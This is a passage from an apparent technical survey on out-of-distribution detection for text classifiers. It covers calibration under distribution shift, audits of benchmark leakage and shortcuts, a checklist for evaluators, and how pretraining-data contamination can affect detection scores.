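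In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest test of shift. They turned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters into decision models and tested them in ten shifted settings, including new subjects, changed class frequencies, unsupported requests and altered lists of options. For the unsupported requests, they used CLINC150 and added "none of the above" to the list of options, so that every request has a correct answer and ECE is well defined.

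Fine-tuning and temperature scaling together lowered the average ECE under shift from 0.289 to 0.087 for the smaller model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger. On new subjects, however, ECE was still 0.08 to 0.17 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on ID data.

Some shifts change only how common each kind of text is. When Saeed and colleagues made some news topics up to 100 times as common as others, detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed the change. A statistical test on how often the model predicted each label detected 95% to 99% of these shifts.

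They also measured how miscalibration affects a system that declines to answer when it is unsure. They used ID data and two other shifted datasets to set thresholds meant to keep the error rate on answered inputs below 10%. With MSP as the score, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests under shift. A score trained to predict errors from several measures of uncertainty reduced this to between 3 and 5 tests.

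## Audits of the benchmarks for leakage

The scores in the earlier sections depend on keeping several sets of text separate: the ID training texts, the ID test texts, the OOD test texts, and any outliers the developer adds to training. Leakage is an overlap between these sets, and it can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

### What overlaps, and which way the score moves

| Overlap | Effect on AUROC | Reason |
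|---|---|---|
| Training outliers and OOD test texts | Up | The classifier has learned to be unconfident on texts like those in the test |
| OOD test texts and the choice of settings | Up | The developer keeps the settings that happen to suit these texts |
| ID training texts and ID test texts | Up | The ID test texts look more familiar than new ID texts would |
| Known classes and part of the OOD test set | Down | Accepting a text that really is ID counts as an error |
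| A trained class and the whole OOD test set | Down, sometimes below 0.5 | The detector has learned that these texts are normal |

AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD texts, so the effect of a leak is easy to calculate. If the OOD test set consists of several groups, and group g makes up a share w_g of it, then

AUROC = Σ w_g · AUROC_g

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on genuinely new texts. If half of the OOD test set resembles the training outliers and the detector scores 0.99 on that half, the reported AUROC is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895. If instead a fifth of the test set is really ID, the detector can only rank those texts at chance against other ID texts, and the reported AUROC is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.74. The two faults can also cancel out. If a fifth of the texts are really ID and just under a third resemble the training outliers, the reported AUROC is 0.80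 again.

Leaks on the ID side work the same way. If a tenth of the ID test texts have near copies in the training data and therefore look more normal than every OOD text, the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.82.

The formula also limits the AUROC a detector can reach. When a share w of the OOD test set is really ID, a perfect detector's AUROC is 1 − w/2, because it scores 1 on the genuine OOD texts and 0.5 on the mislabelled ID texts. Its FPR95, with ID as the positive class, is 0.95w, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts accepts the mislabelled ones at the same rate.

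### Known objects in image test sets

The most thorough inspection of OOD test sets, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), concerns images. It covers 12 test sets used with classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each set and counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of these classes. In Places, a set of scenes, 59.5% of the images contained an object from one of these classes, as did 57.0% in Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi, and 2.5% in the cleanest set. With the 59.5% found in Places, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.70 and an FPR95 of about 57%.

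Some of the overlap was visible in the class names. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". The rest was visible only in the images. For example, a set of photographs of striped textures included a zebra.

Mislabelled images can change the ranking of detectors as well as shrink the gaps between them, because a weak classifier may fail to recognise the known object, give the image a low confidence and get credit for detecting it as out-of-distribution. If every detector scored 0.5 on these images, only the gaps would shrink. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background. A strong network recognises the oranges, an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counts this as an error. A weaker network takes the picture for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence is so low that the benchmark counts the result as a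 success.

Mislabelled images in an OOD test set can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector A scores 0.85 on genuine OOD images and 0.5 on mislabelled ones, while detector B scores 0.83 and 0.7. If a fifth of the images are mislabelled, A scores 0.78 overall and B scores 0.80.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects from Species, the false positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance, the better of the two detectors they plotted. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained a known object.

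They then built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, using a list of a network's five most likely ImageNet classes as a reminder, and discarded doubtful cases. They argue that nobody can automate this step for a difficult test set, because the filter would have to solve the same problem as the detectors being tested.

Researchers now use the cleaner sets alongside the old ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and a second manually curated set, ImageNet-OOD. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses NINCO and a 980-class version of SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the 1,000-class SSB-hard, and leaving out 20 classes would remove little of that leakage.

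### The same fault in text

The held-out texts in News Category are likely to include ID content. Baran and colleagues considered some of its 42 classes so similar that they merged the 42 into 17 before choosing which to hold out. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues trained on the five largest classes and used the remaining 36 as OOD. If a held-out class nearly duplicates a trained one, its headlines are effectively ID but labelled OOD, and the AUROC of 78.9 for MSP is too low. Neither study measured how many such headlines there are.

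CLINC150 had this problem while Larson and colleagues were collecting it. About 31% of the requests that crowd workers wrote as unsupported turned out to be supported. If all of these had stayed in the dataset, a perfect detector would have scored only 0.845. Kim and colleagues later scored 0.977 on CLINC150, so by the formula above, at most about 4.6% of the OOD requests in their test could be supported.

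That bound assumes that the detector treats leftover supported requests like any others. Oddly worded ones would look more unusual, so the true share could be higher, and only reading the requests would show what it is. Even a share of 4.6% could lower an AUROC by up to 2.3 points. Kim and colleagues' three training methods differed by 0.1 points on CLINC150, so a few mislabelled requests could change their ranking.

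### Does a library of books contain the test?

Rawat and colleagues proposed PnPOOD, which trains a classifier on outliers generated by GPT-2. They say that drawing outliers from general collections such as Project Gutenberg's books, as earlier work did, can leak data and make results misleading.

In their introduction, they worry that training outliers and OOD test texts may come from the same domains, which would raise the score. Later they say that some of the books may overlap with the ID texts. That would probably lower the score, because the classifier would learn to be unconfident on texts it should accept. Only the first kind of overlap supports the claim that earlier results were too good.

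Rawat and colleagues measure neither kind. A direct test would be to train the same classifier twice, once with the whole library and once without the passages that resemble the test texts, and compare the two AUROCs. The result would probably depend on the subject, because most Gutenberg books are old enough to be out of copyright. They can easily cover religion or politics but are unlikely to contain much about computer hardware.

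A way to find such passages already exists. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured the overlap between ordinary training and test sets. For each test text, their method finds the most similar training text and records how similar it is, then averages over the test set. Each text becomes a list of word counts, without very common words, and similarity is the cosine between two lists:

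sim(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Overlap between training and test sets can have a large effect on scores. In AIMed, a dataset of sentences about protein interactions, a random split puts sentences from the same document in both sets. When Elangovan and colleagues kept each document entirely within one set, the average similarity between the sets, measured on three-word sequences, fell from 73% to 21%, and the F1 score of a biomedical version of BERT fell from 77.9 to 64.4.

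The effect was less clear on SST-2. Accuracy was 96.8% on test sentences with a similarity of at least 0.75 and 85.0% on those below 0.25, but these groups made up only 3.5% and 1.1% of the test set. When Elangovan and colleagues divided the sentences into four equal groups by similarity, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1%.

Newsgroups could have the same problem as AIMed, because people quote earlier posts in their replies. A random split could put a post in the training set and a reply quoting it in the test set. One of the test posts that Rawat and colleagues print contains part of someone else's message.

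Counting shared words finds copies and close paraphrases, but it cannot determine whether a text is ID. "Book a flight to Oslo" and "Book a table in Oslo" share two of their three informative words, so their similarity is 0.67, but the airline supports only the first request. In SST-2, "good movie" gets the maximum similarity to "it's still not a good movie", which has the opposite label. Auditors should therefore read both texts in a high-similarity pair before deleting either.

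### The repair and its own overlaps

For their newsgroup experiments, Rawat and colleagues made two changes to avoid leakage. They left out the miscellaneous domain, a single group of for-sale notices, because it includes material from other domains. Baran and colleagues later left it out too, citing possible leakage, but neither study reports how many of the notices are about computers or cars. Rawat and colleagues also replaced the books with real posts from the science and religion newsgroups, which do not appear in any test.

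The new outliers are separate posts, but their subjects partly overlap. The science domain includes sci.electronics and sci.crypt (cryptography), which are both close to computing. Religion and Middle East politics also share much of their vocabulary. Sports has no obvious counterpart among the outliers. If related outliers make a test easier, training on them should help more with computers and politics than with sports.

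The results fit that prediction. The table gives the percentage of ID posts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 90% of the OOD posts.

| ID → OOD | No outliers | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers → politics | 72 | 15 | 11 |
| Computers → sports | 72 | 26 | 18 |
| Politics → computers | 61 | 24 | 20 |
| Politics → sports | 63 | 42 | 34 |

Without outliers, each classifier performed about equally well on its two OOD domains. With outliers, it did much better on the domain that resembles them. This evidence is suggestive at best, since there are only two comparisons and sports posts may differ in other ways. The difference in AUROC is clear only for the politics classifier.

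Whether this counts as leakage is also debatable, since no post appears in two sets and a developer who expects questions about computers could reasonably train on posts about electronics. But the resulting score estimates how well the detector handles subjects related to the outliers it was trained on, while a developer usually wants to know how it will handle subjects that nobody anticipated.

The same electronics posts overlap with the ID data of a classifier trained on computer posts, so training on them as outliers could lower its confidence on ordinary questions about hardware. The classifier's accuracy on computer posts was 46% without outliers and 47% with real ones, but accuracy does not measure confidence.

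### Choosing a setting by its result

PnPOOD keeps a generated text only if its distance from the ID centre falls within a window whose width the developer must choose. Rawat and colleagues tried widths of 0, 5, 10, 12, 20 and 25, and kept 10 because it gave the best OOD performance. They do not name the data on which they measured this. If it was the test data, the reported scores are too high. They criticise earlier detectors on similar grounds, noting that settings tuned on one OOD dataset do not carry over to others.

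Such a choice can raise the reported AUROC by chance. A width of 0 keeps no texts, which leaves five real candidates. If all five were equally good and their AUROCs varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would be about 1.2 points above the average. PnPOOD's lead over real outliers was only 1 or 2 points on three of the six pairs.

The chance variation may be much larger than 1 point. In the BERT experiment by Szyc and colleagues, the AUROC of MSP had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across seeds, and they warn that a researcher who chose a seed after seeing the results could put the detectors in almost any order. The same applies to choosing when to stop training, because in some of their image tests AUROC still rose and fell between epochs after accuracy had settled.

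Tuning on separate examples from the same source only partly solves the problem. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* describes 1,763 images of OpenImage-O as designated for validation. This keeps the validation and test images separate, but a setting that suits one part of a collection will probably suit the rest too.

### A trained class labelled as unknown

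One leak reversed a detector's ranking. In the July 2026 preprint, Balachandran tested a detector on Tobacco, a set of scanned documents in classes such as memos, forms and résumés. The classifier was LayoutLMv3, which reads both the words and the layout of a page. Memos served as the OOD class because they resemble the other documents, which makes the test difficult. But the classifier had been trained on memos, and the data used to fit the detector also included them.

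The main detector applied Mahalanobis distance to the 77-number summary of how the embedding responds to changes in the network. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five seeds, before and after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier. Only the labelled probe is trained on OOD examples.

| Score | Memos in the training and fit sets | Memos removed, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|
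| Mahalanobis distance on the summary | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the embedding | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| KNN on the embedding | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Labelled probe on the summary | 1.000 | 0.985 |

Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the original classifier had never seen, also solved the problem. The first detector then scored 0.936 without retraining.

The leak produced an AUROC of 0.326 instead of 0.5, evidently because memos were near the centre of the fit set on the 77-number summary. A class near the centre scores below 0.5, and a class near the edge scores above it. If a detector is fitted on several equally common classes and each is treated in turn as OOD against the others, the AUROCs must average 0.5, because each pair of classes is compared in both directions. For example, if a memo gets a higher OOD score than a form in 30% of pairs, the form gets the higher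 score in the other 70%.

A leak doesn't always reverse the ranking. KNN's AUROC on the leaked memos ranged from 0.28 to 0.83 across the five seeds, and a researcher who saw only the average of 0.634 could easily have concluded that memos were a hard class. Balachandran noticed the reversal, but checking only for scores below 0.5 would miss many leaks of the same kind.

For text, Balachandran repeated the corrected procedure with 15 RoBERTa classifiers, each trained on 20 Newsgroups without Mac hardware, guns or for-sale notices. The better of Mahalanobis distance and KNN on the embeddings scored 0.57 on Mac hardware, 0.80 on guns and 0.70 on for-sale notices. Balachandran says that this confirms both the leak and its correction outside documents. But the preprint gives no score for a newsgroup left in the training data, so there is no leaked result to compare with. The text experiments therefore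 show only how hard the clean tests are. The middling score for the for-sale notices is consistent with Rawat and colleagues' concern that these notices overlap with other groups, but doesn't establish that they do.

In the preprint, Balachandran also retracts an earlier claim that the gap between the labelled probe and the unsupervised detectors grows as OOD data get closer to the ID data, with a correlation of −0.79. The measure of closeness was the AUROC of an unsupervised detector, so the two quantities were bound to be related. With a measure that did not depend on detection, the correlation was −0.035.

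### Finding this leak without retraining

Retraining a classifier for every suspicious class is expensive, so Balachandran proposes a quicker test. It flags a class as leaked if two conditions hold:

- a labelled probe separates the class from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- the better of Mahalanobis distance and KNN scores below 0.65

A classifier learns to separate the classes it trains on, so a probe should easily detect a leaked class. A new class that resembles the in-distribution data is often harder to detect, even with the probe. The unsupervised scores for Mac hardware were poor, but the probe reached only 0.91, so the test correctly did not flag the class as leaked.

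Balachandran checked the test on image classifiers with 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean cases. The test detected 18 of the leaks and passed 31 of the clean cases. Both missed leaks involved the class "cat", which lay near the edge of the fit set in two networks. The one false alarm came from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a related dataset with broader classes that is hard to detect as out-of-distribution even without a leak. All 52 cases come from four trained networks, so they are less independent than cases from 52 separate networks would be.

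Twenty of the clean cases used the same networks and classes as the leaked cases and differed only in the fit set. Removing the class from the fit set raised the better unsupervised score from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00. This is strong evidence that including the class in the fit set causes the low scores. But the higher scores do not predict performance on a new class, because the network had still learned to separate these classes.

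The test is less reliable elsewhere. When Balachandran applied it to the embeddings from the original Tobacco benchmark, it detected the memo leak for only two of the five seeds. It gave no false positives on text, but it has never been tried on a text leak. The newsgroup classifiers were only 70% to 75% accurate, so a probe might not reach 0.95 even on a newsgroup they had trained on. The test would then miss the leak.

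Balachandran also built 24 standard pairs of image datasets and found no sign of the leak. The only pair flagged was again CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10. This is reassuring about the design, because a benchmark that takes its OOD data from another dataset doesn't normally put that data in the fit set. It is weaker evidence about published results, because Balachandran fitted each detector correctly for the audit and so would not have caught a mistake in another researcher's code.

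A benchmark that passes the test can still have other leaks. One of the pairs treats STL-10 as OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. Most of STL-10 is ID by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition. The pair still passed the test, with unsupervised scores of 0.77 and 0.80, because the STL-10 images were not in the fit set.

### Shortcuts are a different problem

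A benchmark with no overlap can still be too easy if it contains a shortcut, which is a difference between the ID and OOD test sets that makes them easy to separate but has little to do with the problem the detector is meant to solve. Removing texts fixes a leak, but fixing a shortcut usually requires different data because it affects the whole dataset.

Arora and colleagues measured how easily word counts separate the ID and OOD texts in their datasets. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the test texts, labeled as ID or OOD, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The classifier ignores word order and is not trained on the sentiment or inference tasks. They call it an oracle because it is trained on OOD examples, which a real detector would not have. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100.

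| ID → OOD | Word-count oracle | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 100.0 | 66.2 | 97.9 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 99.8 | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| MNLI → RTE | 96.7 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| DBPedia, four classes → other classes | 99.6 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| News, top five classes → other classes | 72.0 | 78.9 | 60.2 |

The oracle scored between 96.7 and 100 on all 12 background shifts. It did as well on most of the challenge sets, where the added phrase or the template reveals the answer. It scored lower, at 77.5, on IMDB reviews that people had edited as little as possible.

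A high oracle score shows only that a detector could use the shortcut. On SST-2 → Yelp, MSP came close to chance although the words separate the datasets almost perfectly. Still, a detector that scores 98 on such a pair may be responding only to vocabulary. A low oracle score is more informative. On News Category, MSP did better than the oracle, so it probably used more than the presence of particular words. The oracle is clearly not an upper limit on detection there, although Arora and colleagues introduce it as an estimate of one.

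Text length is an even simpler shortcut. A detector that relied on it would separate SST-2 sentences (about 10 words) from IMDB reviews (about 231) well, but it would also flag any long film review a customer wrote. Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from length by cutting all texts to the same number of words or by comparing only ID and OOD texts of similar length.

### A checking procedure

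These checks are in rough order of cost.

1. List the classes and sources in every set, including the fit set, the training outliers and any data used to choose settings. Look for the same class under two names, such as "cancel flight" among the known intents and "call off a trip" among the unsupported ones.
2. Keep related texts together when splitting the data. Posts from one discussion thread should all go into the same set, as should sentences from one document.
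3. Search for near copies between sets with Elangovan and colleagues' method, and read the closest matches. Word counts have the advantage that they don't depend on the encoder under test.
4. Read about 400 random texts from the OOD test set with the full list of known labels at hand. If none is really ID, the true share is probably below 0.75%. If 20 are, it is probably between 3% and 8%, which could lower a perfect detector's AUROC by 1.5 to 4 points. Don't inspect only the texts that one detector got wrong, because removing those would favour that detector.
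5. Calculate the AUROC of text length alone and of a word-count oracle. If either is close to 1, add a harder OOD set or control for the difference.
6. Choose settings on OOD texts from a source that the test doesn't use, and name that source in the results. If no such texts are available, use settings fixed in advance.
7. Report each OOD group separately as well as the average, and use several seeds. With the variation that Szyc and colleagues found for MSP on news topics, even an average over five seeds has a standard error of about 5 points. When the only change is to remove mislabelled test texts, score the same trained classifiers before and after, so that differences between seeds don't hide the effect.
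8. If one class scores unexpectedly low, take it out of the fit set and score it again. A large rise suggests that the detector had learned to treat it as normal. Then remove the class from the classifier's training data too, retrain, and report the new score.

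## Overlap between benchmarks and pretraining data

Researchers can compare the training, test and outlier sets because they have all three. But the encoder has also been trained on a pretraining corpus, which is far larger and often secret. That corpus may include the texts that a benchmark later uses as OOD.

Test texts from outside the classifier's training distribution are still OOD if they appear in the encoder's pretraining data, because what counts as OOD depends on the classifier's labelled data, not on the encoder's pretraining. But the test score may be a poor guide to performance in use if pretraining covered the test texts better than the OOD texts the classifier will receive.

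### What the encoder may have seen

Suppose researchers test the airline's classifier on requests for meal vouchers. Pretraining could have exposed the encoder to these requests, to their source or to their subject:

| In the pretraining corpus | Example | The test score is a fair estimate if |
|---|---|---|
| The exact test texts | The voucher requests in the test set | users will also send texts that the encoder has seen |
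| Other texts from the same source | Other messages from the forum where the researchers found the requests | OOD texts in use will come from sources the encoder knows as well |
| Texts about the held-out class | Articles about meal vouchers | unsupported requests in use will concern equally familiar subjects |

Pretraining on the exact test texts usually invalidates the evaluation, because a new customer's message cannot have been in the pretraining corpus. However, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that people may deliberately submit web images that a network has already seen. A comment filter could likewise receive copied text.

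Exposure to the source is harder to judge. It is a legitimate benefit for a detector that will be used on public forum posts, but it makes the score too optimistic for one that will be used on a company's private messages.

Knowledge of the held-out class is mostly legitimate. An airline employee can tell that a voucher request is not a booking because they know what a voucher is. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) liken this kind of everyday familiarity to what a network gains from broad pretraining. Knowing only the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and trucks, they picked out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture with CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and reached an AUROC of about 96. Pretraining would not give an encoder this familiarity with a service that the airline introduced later.

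Some text benchmarks almost certainly contain the exact texts an encoder saw in pretraining. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the DBPedia dataset consists of Wikipedia texts. BERT has therefore probably seen texts from both the known and the held-out classes, which may affect the results less than if it had seen texts from only one of the two groups.

### Why scores could rise or fall

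An encoder pretrained on many newsgroup posts and film reviews may place them in different regions of the embedding space before any fine-tuning. A distance-based detector fitted on the posts would then easily flag the reviews. Uppaal and colleagues' near-perfect results with a frozen RoBERTa are consistent with this, but an encoder that had seen neither dataset could also have produced them, because the texts differ so much in length and style.

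Likelihood scores could become worse at detecting OOD texts if the language model has memorised some of them. Suppose the model gives ID texts a perplexity of 20 and unseen OOD texts a perplexity of 33. The perplexity of memorised OOD texts might be only 15, and the detector would rank them as more typical than the ID texts. Memorising the ID test texts instead would make the detector look better than it is. The ratio between a model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning should be less sensitive to memorisation, since a memorised text has a high probability both times.

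The effect on MSP is harder to predict. It depends on where the classifier's decision boundaries fall among the embeddings of the familiar OOD texts.

### Two experiments on images

Fort and colleagues raised the best AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier from about 85% to 96% by fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories.

They do not report how many of those categories match the CIFAR classes. The overlap is probably extensive, because ImageNet takes its categories from a large dictionary of nouns and includes many kinds of dog, bird, ship and truck. Even for the smaller ImageNet-1K, Miyai and colleagues had to exclude some classes from their tests to avoid overlap with their ID datasets. The jump from 85 to 96 therefore includes some benefit from exposure to the held-out classes, but nobody can read its size from the results:

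| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, small | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT, large | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned for fewer steps | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| Vision Transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

The small BiT network was pretrained on the same images as the best networks but scored below 85, so exposure to those images alone was not enough for a high score. The last two rows compare networks of similar accuracy. Pretraining with labels, which directly teaches a network to tell dogs from trucks, raised the score by about four points with Mahalanobis distance and more than seven with MSP.

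Another of their tests shows that a network can have learned a class without the detector using what it learned. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, can classify an image by comparing it with written labels. When Fort and colleagues supplied only the CIFAR-100 names, the AUROC was 69.5. Adding the CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.7 without any change to the network. Developers can use this method only if they know which classes will turn up.

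Miyai and colleagues tested familiar OOD images more directly. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, trained only the last layer on CIFAR-100, and used other ImageNet images as OOD data. The networks had not seen those images, but they had seen others from the same source and classes. The table gives the AUROC of MSP on these images and, for comparison, on iSUN, a set of low-resolution scenes unlike the pretraining data.

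| Network and pretraining | Unfamiliar OOD (iSUN) | Familiar OOD (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo v2) | 68.0 | 49.2 |
| Vision Transformer, with labels | 75.2 | 89.5 |
| Vision Transformer, without labels (iBOT) | 78.8 | 55.5 |

Familiar images were easier to detect than unfamiliar ones after pretraining with labels, and much harder after pretraining without them. Miyai and colleagues explain that pretraining with labels groups the images of each pretraining class into a compact cluster, which tends to lie outside the regions the classifier assigns to its own classes. Without labels, the same images are more spread out, and some fall inside those regions.

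BERT and RoBERTa were also pretrained without labels, so a text classifier that uses MSP might have the same weakness. But most text classifiers fine-tune the whole encoder, so the comparison is loose.

KNN on the frozen embeddings exceeded 99.9 for all four networks on the ImageNet images. Part of that success may be due to image sharpness, because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and the researchers enlarged them to 224. When the ID data was Caltech-101, which has larger images, KNN scored 96.4 for the MoCo network, compared with 85.4 for MSP.

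Neither experiment pretrains the same network with and without the OOD classes, which is the comparison that would isolate exposure.

### Genomes, scanned pages and generated texts

DNA sequences, like text, consist of discrete symbols. Fort and colleagues trained a BERT network on bacterial sequences, first to predict hidden letters and then to classify ten types of bacteria discovered before 2011. The OOD test used types discovered after 2016. AUROC with Mahalanobis distance was 77.5, compared with 64.8 for an older convolutional network.

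The pretraining data also included unlabelled validation sequences, added to improve the result. Some came from bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, which are also OOD for the classifier. The network was therefore pretrained on similar outliers, though not on any of the types of bacteria in the test set. Because the architecture changed too, the gain from the added sequences is unknown.

RVL-CDIP, the standard dataset for document classification, comes from an archive of documents that lawsuits forced US tobacco companies to release. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) surveyed 34 papers with results on this dataset and found that in 22 of them, the models were pretrained on the same archive or on data derived from it.

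The archive's distinctive litigation codes appear on 92% of the dataset's pages, and a classifier given only features of these codes identified the document type 69% of the time. On documents from other sources, image-only classifiers lost as much as 28 points of accuracy, and their ability to separate supported from unsupported documents fell towards chance. Text models lost only 3 or 4 points of accuracy. These classifiers were also fine-tuned on the archive, so the losses cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

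For ordinary text, the closest check comes from Xu and colleagues, whose CoNAL method uses language models to generate outliers. They were worried that these models might have memorised the benchmarks, so they measured what share of the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) in the generated texts also occurred in the test set, and did the same for real texts from the held-out classes. On AG News, the overlap in 7-grams was 1.3% for generated texts and 6.7% for real ones. Generated texts had less overlap on all four datasets and at every n-gram length from two to seven.

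This makes large-scale copying unlikely, but the check can miss several things:

- An average of 1.3% would still allow up to 1,300 complete copies among 100,000 generated texts.
- A close paraphrase can share no 7-grams with the original.
- The check examines the generator's output. It provides no information about what BERT, the encoder in the classifier, saw in its own pretraining.

Xu and colleagues used this indirect method because GPT-3's pretraining data was not available. However, GPT-J, not GPT-3, generated the texts, and its training corpus, the Pile, was public, so a direct search was possible.

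### Looking for exposure

When the pretraining corpus is open, a researcher can search it for the test texts. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a large collection of web pages, for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), the share of a benchmark found in C4 ranged from under 2% to over 50%.

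Exact matching misses edited copies, so developers often count shared n-grams instead. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe one such rule in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*. The rule, used for Google's PaLM model, counts a test text as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occur in the corpus. The researchers object that such rules flag texts that share phrases but differ in meaning, and miss simple paraphrases.

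Short texts make the second problem worse. A ten-word film-review sentence contains only three 8-grams, and all three include the third to eighth words, so changing any one of those six words removes every match. A seven-word request has no 8-grams. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, adapts the n-gram length to each dataset.

Finding overlap does not show that it affected a score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of one question-answering benchmark was contaminated, with virtually no effect on performance. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model did not score lower on two benchmarks after its developers removed the matching questions and answers from the training data and retrained it.

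These results are only partly reassuring for OOD detection. A question-answering model gains most from seeing the answers during pretraining, but a detector has to recognise that a text is unlike the labelled data, and seeing that text without a label could be enough to change whether it does.

When the pretraining corpus is not public, researchers need indirect evidence of overlap. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question is usually arbitrary. Four options have 24 possible orders. If a model gives the published order a higher probability than any of the other 23, the test flags the question as seen.

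One test for leakage flags a multiple-choice question when the model gives the published order of its four options a higher probability than any of the other 23 orders. To evaluate the test, researchers trained LLaMA2 on 500 exam questions and applied the test to those and 500 others. It correctly classified about 71% of the questions after one training pass and about 91% after ten. The one-pass figures imply that it flagged about a fifth of the questions outside the training set, whereas chance alone would flag one in 24. The difference may arise because some published orders are more natural than the alternatives, for example when the options are numbers in ascending order, or because LLaMA2 had seen those questions earlier.

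The test does not work on film reviews or customer requests, which have no options to rearrange. Ni and colleagues mention a related method that changes the order of the questions in a benchmark. Researchers could adapt it to text classification by checking whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's examples in their published order than in a shuffled order. That could reveal whether the model was trained on the dataset's file, but not whether it was trained on the same reviews from their original website.

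If the test texts are written after the encoder's training cutoff, even a closed model cannot have seen those exact texts, though it may still have seen others from the same source or on the same subject. Both the ID and the OOD test texts have to be new, or a detector could separate them by date. News Category already allows a small version of this test, because RoBERTa appeared in 2019 and the dataset's headlines continue until 2022.

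### An experiment that would measure the effect

Researchers seem to have argued that pretraining exposure inflates OOD detection scores on plain text without measuring the effect. *A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gu, Ming et al., 2023) studies the role of pretraining for document classifiers, but scanned pages also have layout and appearance, so the effect needs to be tested separately on plain text.

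To measure the effect of overlap, it is better to pretrain the same encoder with and without the test sources and test both versions on the same texts. Comparing detection on OOD texts found in the corpus with detection on the rest would take less compute, but it would be misleading because the two groups may differ in more than overlap. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, warns that the seen and unseen parts of a benchmark may differ in class or difficulty.

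Jiang and colleagues showed that small models can be pretrained with and without benchmark data to measure the effect of leakage. They pretrained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, using three seeds for each version. Accuracy on SST-2 was 48.3% without the SST-2 data, 54.9% when the corpus included the texts, and 51.0% when it included the texts with their labels. All three figures are below the 55.8% that a model would get by always answering "positive", so they provide little evidence about a properly trained classifier, and the study is more useful here for its design than for its results.

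To study OOD detection, researchers would need at least four encoders:

| Encoder | Texts from the ID source in pretraining | Texts from the OOD source in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

Unrelated text would bring every corpus to the same size. The added texts should exclude the test texts and near copies of them. A further version of C could include the exact OOD test texts, which would separate the effect of memorisation from that of familiarity with the source.

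If exposure helps the embeddings separate the sources, distance-based detectors should do better with C than with A. If memorisation makes OOD texts look normal, detection based on perplexity from a language model pretrained in the same four ways should do worse with C. Comparing C with D would show whether the effects of exposure on both sides cancel out.

Text about a held-out class such as Mac hardware is hard to remove from pretraining data because it is scattered across the web. It would be easier to invent a subject, such as a fictional airline service, and add articles about it to only one pretraining corpus.

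In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on SST-2 and two other benchmarks rose as they repeated the test data in the pretraining data, then began to fall at around ten repetitions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that inserting copies is a valid experiment even if the corpus already contains some, because it measures the effect of the added ones.

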